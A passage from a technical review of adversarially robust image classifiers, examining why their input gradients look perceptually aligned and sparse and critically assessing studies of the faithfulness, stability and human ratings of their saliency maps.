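Two gradients can both lie on the manifold but differ in how well they highlight the object, because changing the background is also a realistic change. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split each image into a signal and a distractor. As in Bhalla and colleagues' definition, a mask marks the signal, and the pixels outside it carry no information about the class. In photographs of cats and dogs with varied backgrounds unrelated to the animal, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold is what remains of the data manifold after masking out the distractor.

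They then consider the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how each class produces images. Its probabilities are undefined for images that no class ever produces, so they assume a slightly noisy version of the data that gives every image some probability. With equally common classes, the gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

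Each $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$, called a score, points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class $j$. If the distractor is the same for every class, its part of the score is the same too. This part cancels because the probabilities add up to one, just as a term shared by all logits cancels in the loss gradient. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier lies entirely on the signal manifold.

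For example, let the first of two coordinates be centred on +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and the second on 0 in both, all with standard deviation 1. At the point (0.5, 0.3), the probability of class A is 0.731. The scores are (0.5, −0.3) for class A and (−1.5, −0.3) for class B, so the gradient is

$$(0.5, -0.3) - 0.731\,(0.5, -0.3) - 0.269\,(-1.5, -0.3) = (0.538,\; 0)$$

The uninformative second coordinate gets exactly zero.

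### Where the cancellation fails

The definition of a distractor in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* is too weak to guarantee this result. Suppose $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $y$ is the class label (+1 or −1) and $n$ is the same random noise in both. On its own, $x_2$ is unrelated to the class, so it counts as a distractor. But the best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$ to remove the noise, so its gradient is equally large on both coordinates. Hooker and colleagues' sixteen-feature data work in much the same way. Bhalla and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by also requiring that the signal alone give the same class probabilities as the whole image.

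The cancellation can also fail when the signal moves. Take the ten-coordinate data from the previous section and add normal noise with standard deviation 0.3. At the point with +1 in coordinate 3 and zeros elsewhere, the gradient of the best classifier is very nearly proportional to

$$(0.25,\; 0.25,\; 1,\; 0.25,\; 0.25,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0)$$

The nearest points of the other class are at distance $\sqrt 2$ and have −1 in one of the four empty task-relevant coordinates. The point with −1 in coordinate 3 is farther away, at distance 2. Lowering any of the four empty coordinates therefore makes the other class more likely, so the gradient is nonzero in each of them.

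The signal still has the largest gradient, by a factor of four, whereas the standard solution in Theorem 1 gives all five coordinates the same gradient. So the best classifier's gradient favours the signal here but is not confined to it. On BlockMNIST the gradient would probably be almost confined to the digit. Turning a 1 into a 0 in place changes one block, while moving the digit changes both, so the nearest images of the other class have the same patch.

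Some datasets have no distractor to separate from the signal. Srinivas and colleagues give ordinary MNIST as an example, because the whole digit is informative and the background is always black. In a large collection of varied classes, backgrounds are often related to the class. If some classes are photographs of nature and others are images of deep space, no part of the image is independent of the label. Srinivas and colleagues accept that even the Bayes optimal gradient can't be expected to single out particular pixels in such cases. The theorem also doesn't rank pixels within the signal, and DiffROAR measures that ranking when most of an image is informative.

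The best classifier isn't always robust, either. Tsipras and colleagues describe a problem with one feature that is right 95% of the time and many weakly predictive features. If an attacker can reverse the weak features, any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy on attacked ones. In this problem, adversarial training therefore moves a model away from the Bayes optimal classifier. The problem has no distractor and no low-dimensional manifold, so it doesn't contradict the theory. But photographs may also contain many weakly predictive features, and robust training would then discard some features that the best classifier uses.

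### Why training removes off-manifold sensitivity first

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing treat all directions alike. Nothing in them refers to a manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain the preference with a simpler method, gradient norm regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient to the loss $\ell$. The two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so the penalty splits:

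$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2\big]$$

The training images all lie on the manifold. To tell them apart, the network has to respond to some changes along it, so shrinking the on-manifold part of its gradient eventually raises the loss, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not. For example, even a slight penalty drives a linear classifier's weights on the always-black corners of images of handwritten digits to zero.

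This argument assumes that the network can adjust the two parts separately, which Srinivas and colleagues don't prove for deep networks. Because backgrounds also vary along the data manifold, the argument explains why gradients become realistic, but not why they would ignore a varied background. For linear models, Srinivas and colleagues argue that any coordinate uncorrelated with the label gets zero weight, but the example with $x_1 - x_2$ shows that this is false when the coordinates share noise.

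### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient norm regularization, randomized smoothing, a penalty on changes in the output caused by noise, and adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget. They varied the strength of each method from zero to far above the usual level. They also trained networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and used robust networks that others had trained on full-size ImageNet.

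Nobody knows the true image manifold, so they estimated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. The directions in which the rebuilt image changes as these numbers vary form a 128-dimensional tangent space. They compared how much the classifier's output changed under random steps of equal length inside and outside this space.

Networks with little or no robust training responded more strongly to off-manifold steps than to on-manifold steps. As robust training got stronger, the off-manifold response fell steadily, while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. The off-manifold response eventually became the smaller of the two, as the theory predicts. With still stronger training, the on-manifold response also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it. The pattern was consistent across training methods.

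But a model can respond less to off-manifold steps than to on-manifold ones and still have most of its gradient off the manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, which split into 128 tangent directions and 2,944 off-manifold ones, a ratio of 1 to 23. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, both kinds of step would change the output equally on average, yet about 96% of the gradient's squared length would be off the manifold. For half of its squared length to lie on the manifold, an on-manifold step would have to change the output about 4.8 times ($\sqrt{23}$) as much as an off-manifold step of the same length. Srinivas and colleagues plot the two responses but don't report their ratio. Their result does show that a standard network's gradient has a larger share off the manifold than a random gradient would, and that robust training brings this share below the random level.

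### A diffusion model as the reference

To put a number on perceptual alignment, one would ideally compare a network's gradient with that of the Bayes optimal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues used the score as a substitute and estimated it with a diffusion model. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of an image $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the estimated score is

$$\frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

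They compared this picture with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the internal activations of another image network. LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

On CIFAR-10, the gradients' similarity to the score rose gradually with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. The reduced ImageNet networks showed the same pattern, and on full-size ImageNet the similarity also rose with robustness. Srinivas and colleagues say that off-manifold robustness correlates well with perceptual alignment, but they support this with curves and don't give a correlation coefficient.

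The score is an imperfect reference because it includes the background. In the two-coordinate example above, the score for class A is (0.5, −0.3), while the best classifier's gradient, which ignores the distractor, is (0.538, 0). Similarity to the score is therefore evidence that a gradient is realistic, but not that it picks out the signal.

For the main CIFAR-10 curves, Srinivas and colleagues also compare the sum of all ten logits' gradients with a diffusion model that has no class information. A term shared by all the logits could distort this sum. They saw no qualitative difference when they repeated the comparison with a single class's gradient and a class-conditional diffusion model. This is reassuring, although a single logit's gradient can also contain a shared term.

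Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal directly in an experiment inspired by BlockMNIST. They placed a handwritten digit and the letter "A" one above the other, in random order. The letter served as a distractor, since it was the same in every image and carried no class information. They then added noise to only the digit or only the letter and measured how much the output changed. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much more pronounced in the adversarially trained network. However, because the letter never varies, adding noise to it also moves the image off the data manifold. A distractor with realistic variation would be a harder test of whether robust models ignore the background.

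### Three regimes and the rise of DiffROAR

Srinivas and colleagues divide robust training into three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate, but their gradients look like noise. Bayes-aligned networks are accurate and respond less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and their gradients resemble the score most closely. Excessively robust networks have stopped responding to on-manifold changes as well, so they lose accuracy and their gradients resemble the score less.

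DiffROAR scores, in contrast, rose with the perturbation budget. The two findings are compatible because Shah and colleagues tested only one or two budgets per norm and probably stayed below excessive robustness. Their largest $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.5. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022), a ResNet-18 trained with that budget still classified 86.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for a standard one. Accuracy falls more steeply than this in the third regime.

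The two measures could also diverge at larger budgets. A gradient that had shrunk to a blurred patch in the middle of the image would look nothing like the score, but if objects tend to be near the centre, it would still rank many object pixels above the background. Running DiffROAR on networks trained with budgets past the peak in alignment would show whether DiffROAR falls too.

### Training the gradient instead of the robustness

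If robustness produces aligned gradients, one can ask whether aligned gradients produce robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. They added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \big(1 - \cos(\nabla f_c(x),\; g(x, c))\big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the output for class $c$, and $g(x, c)$ is a target direction that should make image $x$ look more like class $c$. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the same direction as $g(x, c)$. The term constrains only the gradient's direction, so it doesn't reward small gradients.

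Three of their targets point from the current image towards another picture: one fixed training image of the class, the average of all the class's images, or the nearest image of the class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model:

$$g(x, c) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, this difference estimates the gradient of the best possible classifier. Subtracting the second term removes what all the classes have in common, so this target is closer to the theory than the score alone.

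These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks:

| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Target: one fixed image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Target: class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Target: nearest image | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
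| Target: diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target gave 66.0% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. It also did better on a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 (61.0% compared with 43.0%). Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment term to $\ell_2$ adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.9 points under the $\ell_2$ attack and by 3.9 points under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which the network hadn't been trained against.

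The experiments show convincingly that training the gradient's direction can make a network robust. They are weaker evidence that human-like alignment is the cause, because using one arbitrary photograph per class as the target raised accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack from zero to 46.6%. If the gradient of a class output points towards the same picture from every input, the output depends only on the distance to that picture, so it changes smoothly between images. Much of the robustness may come from this smoothness. The diffusion target adds about 8 points over the best of the cruder targets under the $\ell_2$ attack and about 10 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which suggests that the quality of alignment matters too.

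### Evidence from 2026

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, saw the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face in the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers. However, they judged this by eye on generated images and saw similar structure in one network without adversarial training. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) build on the effect in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a standard classifier's answer. They measure the distance between images by the activations of robust networks, because this agrees with human judgement better than pixel distance does.

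Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability, which they call the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability was high enough.

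They estimated the effective number of dimensions of each set from its variances $\lambda_j$ along perpendicular directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

$d$ ranges from 1, when all the variance is in one direction, to the number of directions, when the variance is the same in each. For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, $d$ is about 10. For a standard network's perceptual manifold, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the network is confident about a wide variety of images that look like noise. Across 18 networks, $d$ fell as robustness rose, but was still about 250 for the most robust ones.

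Salvatore and colleagues then compared the main directions of variation in the two sets, using enough directions to cover 90% of the variance in natural images. The agreement was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

This doesn't contradict the findings about gradients, because a perceptual manifold includes inputs far from any photograph, whereas off-manifold robustness concerns small changes to real images. For example, suppose the data lie along the first axis and the classifier is $f(x) = x_1$. The classifier ignores the second coordinate, which is the off-manifold direction, so its gradient, (1, 0), aligns exactly with the data. But ignoring that coordinate also makes it as confident about (1, 500) as about (1, 0), and the inputs it accepts fill half the plane.

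The starting image also affects what following the gradient produces. Starting from noise, Salvatore and colleagues got recognisable animals only with very robust networks, and only for a few classes. The clearest were a horse, a dog and a deer from a network with 71% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, while a network with 43% accuracy produced nothing recognisable. Ganz and colleagues started from real CIFAR-10 images, and following the gradient of a robust ResNet-18 added visible features of the target class.

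## Sparsity, stability and faithfulness of robust models' gradients

Off-manifold robustness helps explain why robust models' gradients resemble objects, but not why they are often close to zero at most pixels. This sparsity seems to come from the $\ell_\infty$ budget that adversarial training commonly uses. Researchers have also measured whether robust models' gradient maps are stable (a small change to the image changes the map only a little) and whether they are faithful (the highlighted pixels are those the model relies on).

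### Why an $\ell_\infty$ budget favours zeros

Take a linear score with weights (3, −1, 0.5) and an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second. The score falls by

$$0.1 \times (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45$$

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\varepsilon$ moves a linear model's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of a linear model therefore acts like ordinary training with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights.

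Such a penalty favours zeros because shrinking a small weight reduces it as much as shrinking a large one by the same amount. Cutting the third weight from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the attacker's effect by 0.01, and so does cutting it from 0.1 to 0. A feature keeps its weight only if it is useful enough to offset this constant rate of penalty. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the attacker's largest effect is 0.1 times the Euclidean length of the weights, or 0.32. Cutting the third weight from 0.1 to 0 then reduces that effect by only about 0.00016, so the penalty barely favours shrinking a small weight all the way to zero.

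Close to a given image, a deep network's input gradient acts like the weights of a linear model, so training against small $\ell_\infty$ attacks should roughly penalise the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm at each training image.

### Early measurements with the Gini index

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved a version of this argument for models with a single layer. They centre each feature so that its average is $a_i$ in one class and $-a_i$ in the other, and call $a_i$ its strength. If a feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight is positive, one step of adversarial training changes that weight on average by

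$$\overline{\Delta}_i \le c\,(a_i - \varepsilon)$$

where $c$ is a non-negative number that depends on the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.05 loses weight at every step on average, because its bound is $-0.05c$. A feature of strength 0.3 can gain weight. If the weak feature's weight overshoots zero and becomes negative, the corresponding bound for negative weights pushes it back.

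The theorem describes one training step, not the final model. Its assumption of independence also fits photographs poorly, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

To measure sparsity, Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. They sort the absolute scores of a map from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(d)}$, and compute

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

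The index is 0 if all the scores are equal and close to 1 if a single pixel of a large image has all the attribution. For the weights (3, −1, 0.5) it is 0.37.

They compared adversarial training with a standard alternative, ordinary training with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the network's weights. These are the results for Integrated Gradients maps, with gains in the Gini index and losses in accuracy (percentage points) relative to a standard model:

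| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Mushroom and Spambase are tabular datasets, and the models trained on them were logistic regressions, which have one layer. On these datasets the weight penalty did about as well as adversarial training, as the linear argument predicts. On images the penalty did much worse, probably because each entry of a deep network's input gradient is a sum over many paths through the weights, so it can be large even when many individual weights are zero.

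Chalasani and colleagues found similar gains with DeepSHAP, another attribution method, but did not report the plain gradient's Gini index.

They also linked adversarial training to stability by proving that, for one-layer models, it is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the Integrated Gradients between an image and any point within the budget. The entries of these Integrated Gradients add up to the change in the loss. Under the worst attack on a one-layer model, every pixel's change raises the loss, so the $\ell_1$ norm equals the total increase. The penalty therefore keeps the loss stable, which is a narrower property than keeping the ranking of the pixels stable.

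### Total variation and the limit of small budgets

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They start from an exact reformulation of adversarial training for certain losses.

Suppose a classifier's output $f(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, the label is 0 or 1, and the loss is the distance between them. For an image with label 0, the ordinary loss is $f(x)$ and the worst loss under attack is the highest value of $f$ within the budget:

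$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) - f(x)\Big]$$

For label 1, the bracket contains the largest fall instead of the largest rise. Adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus the average of these brackets. This average divided by $\varepsilon$ is a kind of total variation, which measures how much a function goes up and down. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, each bracket divided by $\varepsilon$ approaches the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attack and its $\ell_2$ norm for an $\ell_2$ attack. For the linear score above, the bracket is 0.45, and dividing it by $\varepsilon$ gives 4.5, which equals the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights even without shrinking $\varepsilon$.

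The theorem is about networks that minimise the ordinary loss, $\varepsilon$ times the total variation, and a penalty on large weights. The number of training examples and the number of hidden units grow without limit, while $\varepsilon$ and the weight penalty shrink to zero at linked rates. For example, with $n$ examples and $n$ hidden units, both can equal $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. A subsequence of these networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit has the smallest value of

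$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the data distribution, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of the ratio of the weight penalty's strength to $\varepsilon$. The first term favours sparse gradients, for the same reason as in the linear case.

Lunk and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover deep networks or standard adversarial training with the usual loss. The theorem also assumes that every possible image has positive probability density, whereas photographs are thought to lie close to a low-dimensional manifold.

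The preference for sparse gradients matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest expected loss. With the cross-entropy loss and positive density everywhere, at most one classifier can reach that minimum, because the loss is strictly convex. The $\ell_1$ term then doesn't affect which classifier is selected, so the limit of a shrinking budget can't explain why adversarial training produces sparser gradients than standard training. The effect in practical networks must depend on finite data and a budget that stays above zero.

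Their two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. In the middle of a square, the two labels are equally likely. With 1,000 training points and the cross-entropy loss, standard training produced a very winding boundary there. Total variation training and adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget produced boundaries largely parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on one coordinate. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

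### Gradient sparsity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lunk and colleagues then measured plain gradients in deep networks. They trained five ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and also tested ResNet50 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. As the budget rose, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient fell, and a larger share of its entries were below fixed thresholds.

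Both of those measures depend on the gradient's overall size. Halving every entry would improve them without changing the map's shape or the order of the pixels. Lunk and colleagues therefore also report the Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size:

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

This measure is 0 if all the entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. For (3, −1, 0.5), it is 0.45. The measure also rose with the budget on both datasets, which is better evidence that the gradient concentrates on fewer pixels. Most gradient entries were still close to zero rather than exactly zero.

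In one-hidden-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, the Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without a weight penalty. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and total variation training raised it to 0.22.

Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget gave no such increase on CIFAR-10, and the Hoyer sparsity fell as that budget grew. This fits the $\ell_1$ argument well. But Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR scores rose with both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, so robust models' gradients can rank pixels better without being sparser.

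### Why a sparse map can still be wrong

Sparsity measures don't depend on which pixels have the large values. A map that highlights one corner pixel of every image has an almost perfect Gini index, whatever the model does. The index can also change without any change in how the pixels are ranked. Squaring the scores (3, −1, 0.5) gives (9, 1, 0.25) and raises the index from 0.37 to 0.57, but it doesn't change their order by magnitude, so it wouldn't change any DiffROAR score.

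Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" logits for a photograph of a hummingbird. Adversarially trained networks produced sparser and more structured maps than the standard network for these classes too, although the photograph shows neither object. A viewer who saw only such a map could easily take its neat appearance as evidence for the wrong class.

### Stability and faithfulness on three datasets

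Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity, stability and faithfulness on the same networks. They used Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset they trained a standard network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an added smoothing block. They averaged every measure over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

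The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.1 for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for ImageNette. On pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, roughly three times the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. The reported 54.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would be remarkably high for such a large budget, so the attacks used to measure it may have been smaller. The ImageNette network was barely robust, with 12.2% accuracy under attack.

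These are the results for plain gradients:

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
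| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two datasets and slightly sparser on ImageNette. It also made them more stable. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the prediction unchanged, the maps changed less for the adversarially trained networks.

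Relative output stability, for which lower is better, got worse on all three datasets. It compares the change in the map $\phi$ with the change in the logits $z$, and takes the worst case over nearby images $x'$ with the same prediction:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\|(\phi(x) - \phi(x'))\,/\,\phi(x)\big\|}{\|z(x) - z(x')\|}$$

The division in the numerator is elementwise, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator away from zero. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust model's explanation may fluctuate even when the model's output hardly changes.

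But adversarial training could worsen this ratio without making the map less stable. For example, if a standard network's map changes by 40% while its logits move by 2, the ratio is 0.2. If a robust network's map changes by 20% while its logits move by 0.5, the ratio is 0.4. Sparsity can also raise the ratio, because dividing by entries close to zero turns tiny changes into large relative ones. The increase from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that explanations became less stable.

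The ROAD score, the most direct measure of faithfulness here, is the average fall in the network's output as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better. Adversarial training alone changed the plain gradient's score by −0.01, +0.03 and 0.00. On Fashion MNIST, the gradients became much sparser but no more faithful. Integrated Gradients improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette.

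These small differences don't contradict the DiffROAR results. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so a robust network can score lower even if its ranking is just as good, because it tolerates damaged images or is less confident on intact ones. ROAD may therefore understate the benefit of adversarial training, but these figures show little sign of a benefit for plain gradients.

### The smoothing block and the human study

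The smoothing block blurs the network's internal feature maps after an early layer, to make the gradient vary more smoothly from one image to the next. It applies a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter to each channel, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps.

Bhusal and colleagues support this aim with a bound for one-layer models $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, under which the gradient changes little if $H$ has little curvature and $w$ is short. However, the gradient of such a model is always a multiple of $w$, so the ranking of pixels by gradient magnitude never changes and the bound concerns only the gradient's size.

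The block restored much of the lost output stability on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette, but changed it by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Placing the block after the second or third stage of the CIFAR-10 network gave slightly worse output stability than using no block. The clearest benefit was on ImageNette, where ROAD rose from 0.13 to 0.19. This gain comes from the smoothing, since adversarial training alone left the score unchanged.

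The human study asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not know which network had produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification:

| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
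|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% chose the standard network's. Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as "sharper but incomplete".

Participants trusted the adversarially trained network more than the standard one, although on CIFAR-10 it misclassifies 19.5% of unaltered images and the standard one misclassifies 9.1%. Their ratings show that they prefer clean maps, but not that such maps help them judge whether a classification is right.

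### Traffic signs and other recent measurements

Adversarial training doesn't always make gradient maps sparser. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16 networks on American and German traffic signs with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. The Gini index of plain gradients fell by 0.03 on the American signs and rose by 0.03 on the German ones. The maps for the American signs also looked noisier than those of the standard network. With a budget of 0.1 they looked sparser, but accuracy fell from about 97% to 93%.

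The study's main proposal is pruning, which removes the least important 10% to 20% of a network's weights. In the ROAD test on American signs, accuracy fell faster for nearly all the pruned networks than for the standard and adversarially trained ones. Suwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the pruned networks' gradients are more faithful. But pruned networks may just lose accuracy faster when any pixels are missing. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would help distinguish the two explanations.

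Such comparisons also depend on details of the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the size of the removed regions, the values that replace them, and whether confidence is measured for the predicted or the correct class. A difference of 0.03 in a ROAD score could easily depend on one of these choices.

A noisy gradient map may still be faithful to the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLU units bend at zero. On Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, networks with sharper bends had gradient maps with more fine-grained detail. The specks in a standard network's map can therefore accurately reflect a function that changes abruptly with individual pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that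 methods such as SmoothGrad remove the specks by explaining a smoother substitute for the network, which makes the explanation somewhat less faithful to the original.

Adversarial training instead changes the network, so the cleaner map can accurately describe the new network. But if noisy and clean maps can both be faithful, a cleaner map is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that gradient maps are harder to disturb when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The paper proposes training towards such regions as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that outside image classification, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful, because robust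 features need not match patterns that people recognise.

### Which model the map explains

In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion MNIST, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. The smoothing block lowered accuracy on ImageNette further, to 66.6%.

Robust models' lower accuracy limits how people can use their gradient maps, because a robust model's gradients explain only that model. If a hospital uses a standard classifier for its accuracy, it can't train a robust copy to get clearer maps and present them as explanations of the standard classifier's decisions.

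The accuracies imply that the standard network is right and the robust one wrong on at least 10.4% of CIFAR-10 test images and 25.5% of ImageNette ones. On those images, the robust model's map would explain a different prediction from the standard model's. Bhusal and colleagues use only images that all the networks classify correctly, so their measurements leave these cases out. Even when two models agree, they may rely on different pixels, because adversarial training can discard weak features that the standard model uses.

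Someone who wants the clearer maps therefore has to use the robust model itself and accept its errors. Training with a smaller budget may reduce those errors. Lunk and colleagues found that small budgets made the gradients sparser while keeping accuracy close to that of standard training. On the American traffic signs, a budget of 0.01 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. However, Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR scores rose with the budget, so a smaller budget probably improves the ranking less.
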